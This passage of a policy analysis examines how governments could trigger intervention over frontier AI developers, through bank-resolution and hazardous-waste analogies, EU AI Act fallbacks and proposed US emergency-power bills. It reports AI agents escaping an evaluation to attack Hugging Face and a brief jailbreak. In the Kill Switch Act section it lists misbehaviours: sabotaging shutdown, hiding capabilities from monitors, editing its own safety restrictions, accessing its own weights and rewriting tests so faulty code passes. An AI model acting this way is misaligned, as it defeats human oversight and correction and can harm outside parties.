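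On the other side, some of the restraint seems to have required a large sacrifice. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later said that it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He also called the six-week delay substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That delay went beyond the February policy, in which Anthropic makes no promise to wait for careless rivals in a close race. However, both companies' accounts of what they lost through restraint are self-reported, and investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a major index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

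A firm will wait without any agreement if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Anthropic spent part of its six-week delay improving the protection of its weights, which are among its most valuable property, and a company would have reason to do this even if it cared nothing for the public. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes its own exposure seriously than that it would make a large sacrifice for everyone's benefit. Self-interest less easily explains the months it spent holding back Mythos.

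Good practice has also spread without any binding agreement. After Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators within days. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. But imitation works best for practices that demand little of a company, and it can also weaken safety practices. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's withdrawn pledge as an excuse to weaken their own.

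Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a standing industry body to develop and share safety practices. It can spread methods that its members already want to use, but it cannot make a member accept a costly delay, whereas an abatement district can make an unwilling homeowner pay for a well.

### Faults of one firm and hazards of all

Developers could have prevented many of the year's worst events without an agreement among themselves. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI has traced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack to its own research environment more than two months earlier, and calls the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message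 board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could have stopped the test without asking any competitor, and a two-day interruption would hardly have made it lose the race.

Other hazards depend much more on what rivals do.

| Hazard | What one developer can do alone | What it needs from the others |
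|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of a test | Isolate the test, act on alerts, stop the run | Little, apart from early warning of similar behaviour |
| People misuse a released model | Restrict access and detect misuse | Comparable safeguards, or users will switch to a weaker-guarded model |
| Thieves copy the weights | Guard its own copy | Equal security wherever a model has the same dangerous ability |
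| Nobody knows how to align or monitor stronger models | Do the research and publish it | Willingness to adopt the results, and to wait for them if necessary |
| AI speeds up the building of AI | Study each new model before using it to build the next | A similar wait, or the cautious developer falls behind and the danger remains |

The test incidents belong mostly in the first row. The fault is common, since several companies had such incidents, but each company may still be able to correct it. Competition may have contributed, since a developer with a close rival has reason to hurry its tests, but inexperience with large numbers of agents would produce the same pattern. A duty to isolate tests and report incidents would address either cause without requiring the companies to bargain with one another first. Prompt reporting would also help other developers. OpenAI published its full account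 on 26 August, about three months after the behaviour emerged. An earlier warning might have helped others look for it, if OpenAI had recognised the problem in time to give one.

The case for collective failure depends on the later rows, especially the last. Anthropic's 14-day rule gives its researchers time to study a new model but gives Google and OpenAI no reason to wait. The companies have publicly recognised this danger but have announced no joint limit on it. The White House accord deals with oversight inside each company, which could support a joint limit but not replace one.

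The state may share the blame for that gap. Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. AI companies have reason to fear that an agreement would be unlawful, as Texas oil owners did before 1949, so the lack of one is poor evidence that they are unwilling to cooperate.

It is also early to judge whether AI developers have failed. Oil owners needed years to negotiate a unit, and the AI companies' leaders have backed pacing for only a few months, although OpenAI raised the idea more than three years ago. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, a swarm able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. The companies would then still have time, but much less than the oil owners had. Legislation had not filled the gap either. *November 2026 US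 Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the sponsor of one federal AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still reworking it at the start of December.

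## Statutory triggers for intervention

People can agree that frontier AI is a shared hazard and still disagree about whether its developers have failed to manage it. Legislators can define failure or danger in advance by writing a trigger for intervention into law. The trigger they choose largely determines how early the state intervenes and how often it does so unnecessarily. The orders officials could then give a developer, for example under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, are a separate question.

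### Five conditions a law can use

The simplest trigger is harm that has already occurred. FEMA's buyout money reached Rancho Palos Verdes only because the president had declared a disaster, and federal terrorism insurance pays only after the Treasury certifies an attack. Such a condition is seldom met by mistake, because the damage is visible and an official who wants more power can't easily invent it, but it comes too late to protect the first victims.

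A statute can tie intervention to a measured warning sign, a number that crosses a set threshold before the harm occurs. Since the early 1990s, American regulators have had 90 days to close a bank, or justify some other course, once its equity falls to 2% of its assets. Numerical thresholds leave officials little room to delay or play favourites, but they may be based on the wrong measure. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until shortly before it failed in March 2023, because the official measure excluded most of the fall in the value of its bonds. Thresholds also go out of date, as the cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have done, and firms can manage their activities to stay just below them.

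A missed deadline is the easiest trigger to check. It suits cases where the problem is delay, such as when an agency is slow to write a rule or an industry is slow to write a standard. However, a deadline does not measure how dangerous the hazard is on that date, and people who rush to meet it may do the work badly.

The state can also wait to intervene until private parties have failed to agree. Those parties usually know more about the hazard than officials do, and fear of the state's terms may persuade a hold-out to negotiate. But someone must decide when the talks have failed, and talks can go on for years, as they did for more than eight years among the owners of Prudhoe Bay. A party that likes things as they are has reason to prolong the talks. A deadline deals with that delay, but not with a party that expects to like the state's terms and so has reason to wreck the talks.

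Finally, a law can rely on an official's determination that the danger exists. An official can respond to a danger that legislators did not foresee, which matters for a technology that changes as fast as AI. But officials may also act for political reasons or wait too long, as Governor Newsom arguably did when he took more than six months to grant Rancho Palos Verdes its proclamation. Legislators often try to limit this discretion by requiring written evidence. The U.S. Code's *Federal Reserve System Provisions* (2023), for instance, require the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, to evaluate in writing the evidence for a "liquidity event" before the government can set up an emergency guarantee programme.

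### Permission, duty and default

Once the condition is met, a law may permit the state to act or require it to. Permission lets an official weigh circumstances that the legislators didn't foresee, but it also lets the official do nothing. A duty removes that choice only if the official can't keep the condition from being met. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking*, a summary of the statute, the Federal Reserve must act when it finds that a bank holding company with at least $250 billion in assets is a serious threat to financial stability, and two-thirds of a council of regulators agree. It can then stop some of the company's activities and, if necessary, make it sell assets. But because the duty depends on the Federal Reserve's own finding, a reluctant board could avoid acting by not making that finding.

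A duty tied to a date or a published number is harder to avoid. A hammer provision goes further. If the deadline passes without the required action, a strict default rule takes effect without an official's decision.

### When acting is worth its cost

A trigger can fire when there is no real danger, or fail to fire when there is. Making it more sensitive reduces the second kind of error and increases the first. Acting is worth its cost when

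p × L × e > C

where p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, e is the share of that loss that action would avert, and C is the cost of acting. Suppose L is $100 billion, e is 0.5 and C is $2 billion. Action then saves $50 billion if the danger is real, so it breaks even when p is 2/50, or 4%.

An official who always intervened when the chance of disaster was exactly 4% would, on average, raise 24 false alarms for every real one. The 25 interventions would cost $50 billion, as much as the one that was needed would save. The policy is reasonable, but few officials would keep their jobs through 24 false alarms in a row. This is one argument for writing the trigger into law before anyone has to take the blame for using it.

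The threshold is sensitive to the other numbers.

| Change from the example | Chance of danger at which acting breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Acting costs $10 billion | 20% |
| Acting averts only a tenth of the loss | 20% |
| The loss is $1 trillion | 0.4% |

Waiting tends to improve the evidence but reduce what action can achieve. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a danger that would cause a $100 billion loss, and that acting now would cost $2 billion and avert half of that loss if the danger is real. Acting now then has an expected net benefit of $3 billion (10% of $50 billion, minus $2 billion). Suppose also that after a year the government would know for certain whether the danger was real, and would act only if it was. If action could still avert 40% of the loss, waiting would have an expected net benefit of $3.8 billion (10% of $40 billion minus the $2 billion cost, or 10% of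 $38 billion) and would be the better choice. If action could avert only 10%, waiting would be worth $0.8 billion. The two choices are equal when late action would avert 32% of the loss.

A trigger that requires harm to have already occurred is the extreme case of waiting. By then p is 100%, but if nobody can reverse the loss, e is zero for that loss, and so is p × L × e, however large L is. The trigger can still prevent later losses, so it works fairly well for hazards that cause a series of modest losses, such as car defects, but it is of little use when the first serious event causes most of the damage the hazard will ever do.

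Legislators can partly fix this by making a smaller event of the same kind the trigger. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, but if Amodei is right about what a more capable swarm could do, it was a warning of something far worse. A law could require an investigation, or a temporary halt to similar tests, after any incident of that type. This helps only if small accidents come before the large one, which they may not.

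The formula is less useful for the largest dangers. If L is $10 trillion, the threshold in the example falls to 0.04%, and nobody can tell a 0.04% chance from a 0.004% chance for an event that has never happened. At that scale, the formula could justify almost any intervention, even an unwise one. C should also include the risk that officials will abuse the power, which is hard to estimate in dollars.

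The formula is more useful for comparing responses. A $10 million inspection that on average averts 5% of a $100 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 0.2%. So a law could set a low threshold for demanding information, where a mistake does little harm, and a much higher one for stopping a company's work.

### How the United States closes a failing financial giant

American officials had few options during the 2008 financial crisis when the failure of a large company threatened the whole financial system. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the government take over such a company and wind it up. Under the U.S. Code section *Systemic risk determination*, at least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must first recommend the takeover in writing and explain, among other things, why ordinary bankruptcy would not be suitable.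 If the company is mainly a broker or an insurer, a different agency or official replaces the FDIC.

The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the president, then decides whether the case meets seven conditions:

1. The company has defaulted or is in danger of defaulting.
2. Its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm financial stability.
3. No viable private alternative can prevent the default.
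4. The effect on creditors, shareholders and others is appropriate, given the benefit to financial stability.
5. A takeover would avoid or reduce the harm, taking into account its cost to the Treasury and the extra risk-taking it might encourage.
6. A regulator has ordered the company to convert any convertible debt covered by such an order.
7. The company meets the statute's definition of a financial company.

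The trigger combines a warning sign, a failure by private parties and an official's determination. If the Secretary finds that all seven conditions hold, the statute requires action ("shall take action"), but it does not require the Secretary to make that finding.

If the company's directors consent, the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver. If they object, the Secretary petitions a federal court in Washington under seal, and the U.S. Code allows the company to argue its case at a confidential hearing. The judge may review only two of the seven findings, that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default, and only to decide whether they were "arbitrary and capricious." The judge can't overrule the Secretary's finding that the company's failure would threaten financial stability, although that is the main justification for the takeover.

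If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the law grants the petition automatically. If the judge denies the petition, the government can amend and refile it immediately. The company can appeal, but no court can suspend the takeover during the appeal. Anyone who recklessly reveals the proceedings faces up to five years in prison. The secrecy and speed make sense for a company whose creditors would pull their money out if they heard of the petition, but the company gets very little time to defend itself. After the appointment, the Secretary must notify congressional leaders within 24 hours, the FDIC must publish a report within 60 days, and Congress's auditors must review the decision.

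The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) describes how the agency would put only a global bank's parent company into receivership and move the operating subsidiaries to a temporary "bridge" company, so that customers could keep using them. Shareholders and unsecured creditors would stay with the old parent and absorb the losses. The FDIC would replace the most senior managers. It could also lend the bridge company money from a special fund, and it expects the private sector to repay that money. The process would probably take nine months or longer. By law, a receivership ends after three years, with up to two one-year extensions and further time only to finish lawsuits.

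Nobody knows whether this would work for a global bank. When the FDIC published its plan in April 2024, its chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said that until the agency had successfully closed a global American bank, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done," as the ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported. Large financial companies must write plans for their own bankruptcy. According to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a company must revise its plan if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find that it is not credible. American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* reported that the two agencies had found shortcomings in the latest plans from four of the five largest American banks.

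Parts of this design could be applied to AI developers. A receiver could keep a widely used model running for hospitals and businesses while taking control of the dangerous work away from those who had mismanaged it. But the trigger would have to be different, because a financial company qualifies for receivership by running out of money, and an AI developer can be dangerous while it is profitable. Bank regulators can also judge insolvency from accounts and long experience, whereas nobody has an equally settled measure of how close an AI developer is to losing control of its systems.

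### Why officials used an older power in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023 and Signature Bank failed that Sunday. Around nine-tenths of the deposits at each bank were above the FDIC's $250,000 insurance limit. The FDIC must normally close a bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means that uninsured depositors risk losing money. Officials feared that if these depositors lost money, others would rush to withdraw theirs from other banks on Monday morning.

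Title II could not solve this problem because its definition of a financial company excludes insured banks, which the FDIC could already close under separate powers. The law firm Freshfields describes Title II as a back-up that gives the FDIC similar authority over other financial companies. Officials might have used it to take over Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, but the frightened depositors had their money in the bank itself.

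Instead they used the systemic risk exception, which dates from 1991 and lifts the least-cost rule when following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. It requires the same approvals as Title II, from two-thirds of each board and from the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the president. By Sunday evening the government had promised to protect every depositor at both banks. It did not protect the shareholders, and it recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge on other banks.

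The American Banker article argues that the rescues of Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse prove that regulators have not solved the problem of "too big to fail" banks. Silicon Valley Bank is weak evidence against Title II, which did not apply to it. Credit Suisse is stronger evidence, because the Swiss authorities had prepared a procedure for winding up a global bank but chose a state-supported takeover by UBS instead. Officials in both countries acted within days when faced with a panic, so a trigger that depends on their judgement need not be slow. But they chose what seemed safest that weekend, and a tougher, untried procedure would always have looked riskier.

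### A ban that arrived by default

In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write the main federal rules on hazardous waste. The EPA took about three and a half years, and finished only after a court ordered it to. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 set deadlines for the EPA to decide how companies must treat each type of hazardous waste before putting it in or on the ground. If the EPA missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically.

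| Type of waste | Deadline | What happened if the EPA had set no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | A ban on land disposal |
| The "California list", including liquid wastes with cyanides or toxic metals | 8 July 1987 | A ban on land disposal |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Companies could use only landfills and ponds of a higher standard, and had to certify that no practical treatment was available |
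| Second third | 8 June 1989 | The same |
| Last third, and any earlier wastes still without a rule | 8 May 1990 | A ban on land disposal |

People called the milder default the "soft hammer" and the bans the "hard hammer". The EPA met the deadlines backed by the hard hammer, issuing its main rule on solvents and dioxins the day before the ban was due and signing the rule for the last third on the day of the deadline. But it left many wastes in the first two thirds without treatment standards at their deadlines, so the soft hammer applied to them until the 1990 rule covered them. This pattern suggests that the severity of the default mattered, although the EPA also had more time for the later wastes.

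A statutory hammer, a restriction that takes effect automatically if a regulator misses its deadline, can work by changing companies' incentives. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that dislikes a coming rule benefits from delay and has reason to lobby or sue for more. Under the 1984 amendments to US hazardous waste law, delay could leave a company with no legal way to dispose of its waste, so it had reason to want a workable rule on time.

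The hammer provision left the EPA some room for delay. The agency could postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked enough treatment plants, and it did so for many wastes. It also gave the last third of the wastes three more months after the 1990 deadline. Meeting a deadline did not guarantee a sound rule. In 1992 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the 1990 rule because they let companies dilute some wastes without properly treating the toxic substances in them. Haste may have contributed to these flaws, but the agency had also chosen its reading of the law deliberately.

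### Two fallback powers in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets broad duties and leaves much of the technical detail to others. Developers of general-purpose models can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the industry and other groups. Companies that make "high-risk" systems, for uses such as recruitment or medical devices, are waiting for technical standards from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that once the EU publishes references to these standards in its Official Journal, systems that follow them are legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, a fallback power if either the code or the standards fail.

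Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 56(9), which gives the Commission its power over the code. The code was due by 2 May 2025. If it could not be finished by 2 August, or if the Commission's AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission "may" impose common rules. Either a missed deadline or an official's determination can therefore trigger the power, but the Commission has no duty to use it.

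The experts missed the first deadline but published the code on 10 July 2025, and the Commission endorsed it just before the August deadline, so it did not need common rules. The threat of such rules may have helped, but the developers also wanted a clear way to comply with duties that began on 2 August. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the trigger works.

The trigger also depended on whether a code existed, regardless of who signed it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither decision gave the Commission new power over the company under Article 56(9), but a developer of the most capable models that does not sign the code must still show that it complies by other adequate means.

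Under Article 41, the Commission may write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline, or deliver a standard that neglects fundamental rights or does not match the request. The EU must also have published no reference to a suitable standard and not expect to publish one "within a reasonable period". A late standards body can therefore prevent the Commission from stepping in as long as it can plausibly promise to finish soon.

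The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were late in delivering standards for the EU AI Act. A timeline from the Council of the EU lists an original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2026. Smith, in a newsletter post, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the need for a large and diverse committee to agree, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025, to deliver by the last quarter of 2026. These included a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, critics said the measures weakened the principle of consensus. The bodies adopted a standard on quality management on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard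 on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Even a finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission has reviewed it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The EU postponed the deadline rather than rely on the fallback. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, whether or not the standards were ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which legislators adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble lists the delayed availability of standards and of common specifications among the reasons. The Commission had the power to write those specifications, so its inaction was part of the case for delay.

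The 2026 amendments left Articles 41 and 56(9) unchanged but altered Article 56(6). They removed the Commission's power to approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. They also made the Commission, rather than the AI Office and a board of national representatives, responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, though it must take the board's opinion into account. Article 56(9) still refers to the AI Office's judgement, but this may matter little because the office is part of the Commission. The wording does not clearly settle whether the Commission could still impose common rules if it found the code inadequate years after August 2025. That power would be valuable, since a code written for the models of 2025 may suit later ones badly.

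The AI Act contains one small default that resembles a hammer provision. Makers of high-risk biometric systems can often certify their own products if they follow the official standards. Where neither standards nor common specifications exist, Article 43 requires them to use an outside assessor. This stricter rule applies without any official's decision, and it gives makers a reason to want the standards finished. The 2026 amendments kept the rule but postponed it along with the other high-risk duties.

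A legislature could write a stronger hammer for frontier developers. It might provide that, from a fixed date, no developer may use a new model to build a more capable one until 60 days after the new model's training ends. The rule would not apply if the developers had agreed before the fixed date on a joint wait that outside evaluators could check. Developers that wanted a shorter or more flexible wait would then have more reason to reach an agreement in time. They would also have more reason to lobby the legislature to postpone the date, and the European example suggests that they might succeed.

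## Emergency powers over frontier AI

An emergency order is a binding instruction from an official to a firm to restrict, slow or stop an activity. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law letting federal officials issue such orders over AI. Two bills in the House of Representatives would do so. In June, the Commerce Department used an export law to much the same effect on Anthropic. The European Commission already has the power to restrict or recall models.

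### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

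The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, its operator offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The department would revise these definitions every year, which should keep them current.

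The revenue test leaves a gap if it applies to each model separately. A model that goes on sale in July has no revenue from the year before, so the bill would not cover its developer until January at the earliest, and those are the months when people know least about the model. If the test counts revenue from all of a developer's large models together, there is no gap. The department could decide by rule which reading applies, but until then, a developer facing an order would have good reason to contest it in court.

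Developers would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account, or shut the model down. The department must also consider requiring milder measures matched to the severity of the risk, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving dependent services to an earlier version. These measures could let a hospital that uses the model keep working while its supplier dealt with the fault.

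The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of "covered incident" had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
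- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor, and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the condition about deaths and damage requires actual harm. The others are warning signs, so the Secretary can act before a disaster. But the bill sets no minimum severity for them. For example, a coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its faulty program will pass has pursued a goal its operator did not intend. Read literally, the bill would require the developer to report this to the government within 15 days and would let the Secretary issue an order. The main protection against an absurd order is that it must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

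Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that receives an order must act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn users where it can. Officials would check that the company had complied, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington. A financial company facing a takeover under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act can briefly argue its case to a judge beforehand, but under the Kill Switch Act no judge would see the order until it was in force. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one,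 so a temporary measure could last until the Secretary or a court ended it.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher figure is more than 14 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its models. But a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and keep defying the order. The bill's other sanction, a lawsuit by the Attorney General, is therefore necessary, because a large company would find an injunction much harder to ignore.

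### Why the Hugging Face attack might not have counted

The bill's text might not cover the July attack by OpenAI's agents, even though it looks like the kind of event the bill's sponsors had in mind.

One obstacle is that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation, which OpenAI said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that its evaluation was still running throughout the breach. OpenAI had also told the models to hack, so its lawyers could dispute how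 far the models' goal was unintended.

The other obstacle is that one of the models was not on the market. Anadolu Agency reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced system still in internal testing. Outsiders could not use or pay for the unreleased system, so on its own it would fail both the access test and the revenue test. An order covering only GPT-5.6 Sol would have left the more advanced system running.

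The exclusion for testing is useful because developers find out whether a model will sabotage or deceive them by giving it the chance to, and they would have reason to look less hard if every such finding could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it when a system acts on computers outside the test's agreed boundary. To reach unreleased models, Congress would also have to drop the sales requirement for the largest models.

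A shutdown capability alone would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test and chose not to. The reporting rule would not have brought in the government quickly enough either, since the attack lasted six days and a developer would have 15 days to report it.

Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His position has improved since House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post in November. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. From January, according to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but not to override a presidential veto, which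 takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, so a strong AI law probably needs either his consent or many Republican votes.

### Acting before an incident

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act combines routine oversight with an emergency power. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' main duties under the bill include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with requirements that vary by company size.

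According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. These thresholds are higher than those in the Kill Switch Act, but the Secretary could act before the harm happened. Predicting harm without precedent is hard, though, and a cautious official might wait until the evidence was overwhelming. The Kill Switch Act's test, whether a particular event has occurred, is easier to apply, but the Secretary can't order anything until one has. The two approaches could work together, with a small incident serving as evidence that a larger one is imminent.

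The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that much training costs about $140 million, which is close to the Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold. The gap between the two thresholds would change as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, so a model could be trained with twice as many before the Kill Switch Act applied to it. The FRONTIER Act's threshold would stay at 10^26 operations and cover more developers over time.

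Most of the argument over the FRONTIER Act has been about state law. A June draft by the same two sponsors would have overridden state rules for three years, and the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The technology industry wants a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes "Three years is a lifetime in AI" from Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who objects to the three-year idea.

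This affects emergency powers because a state can act as a second backstop if federal officials do nothing. The July bill's list of three subjects does not include emergency orders, so a state might still be able to create its own power to stop a model. But if it could not require developers to report incidents to it, it would have to rely on what they chose to disclose or what the federal government passed along.

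On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. By the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text. Lieu, who would also reject a federal law that capped what states could do, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

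Anthropic wants a broader power than either bill would give. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier, but the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a deployment (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, extended the idea to training and internal use. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, training run or internal deployment that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This power would have covered the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

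Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that developers could still use the model for safety work during this period. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds above which developers had to show matching improvements in safety, but Amodei suggested no values. As with Trahan's revision, states could adopt stricter rules, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. He presented the proposal as an early outline, so it has not yet faced the drafting problems found in the Kill Switch Act.

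The European Union's power is already law. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that the Commission's own evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the Kill Switch Act's maximum rate. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not cover a dangerous internal test either.

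| | When officials may act | What they may demand | Does it reach unreleased models? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident outside testing | Limits on a system, up to shutdown | Probably not | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | When a catastrophic risk is imminent | Suspension of a model, or limits on it | Depends on the final text | Under revision, with one lead sponsor undecided |
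| Amodei's proposals | When the risk to the public is unacceptable | A halt to release, training or internal use | Yes | An outline, with no bill text |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | When necessary and appropriate | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Generally not | Law |

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to the models without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

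Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The worry seems to have begun with a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that it amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

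Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The law firm Mayer Brown, which had less at stake, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern. But the firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to ban access by every foreigner worldwide, regardless of country or purpose. It also notes that the order reportedly followed a warning to senior officials from another American company. A process that can start with one company's private complaint about another's product needs a reliable way to check the complaint.

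The legal basis was just as unusual. Commerce regularly informs companies by private letter that they need a licence for a particular sale, such as a sale of chip-making equipment to China. To use such a letter here, it had to treat an AI model as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. Companies had long relied on three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce concluded that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it had none.

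A customer with employees in Canada sued over the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

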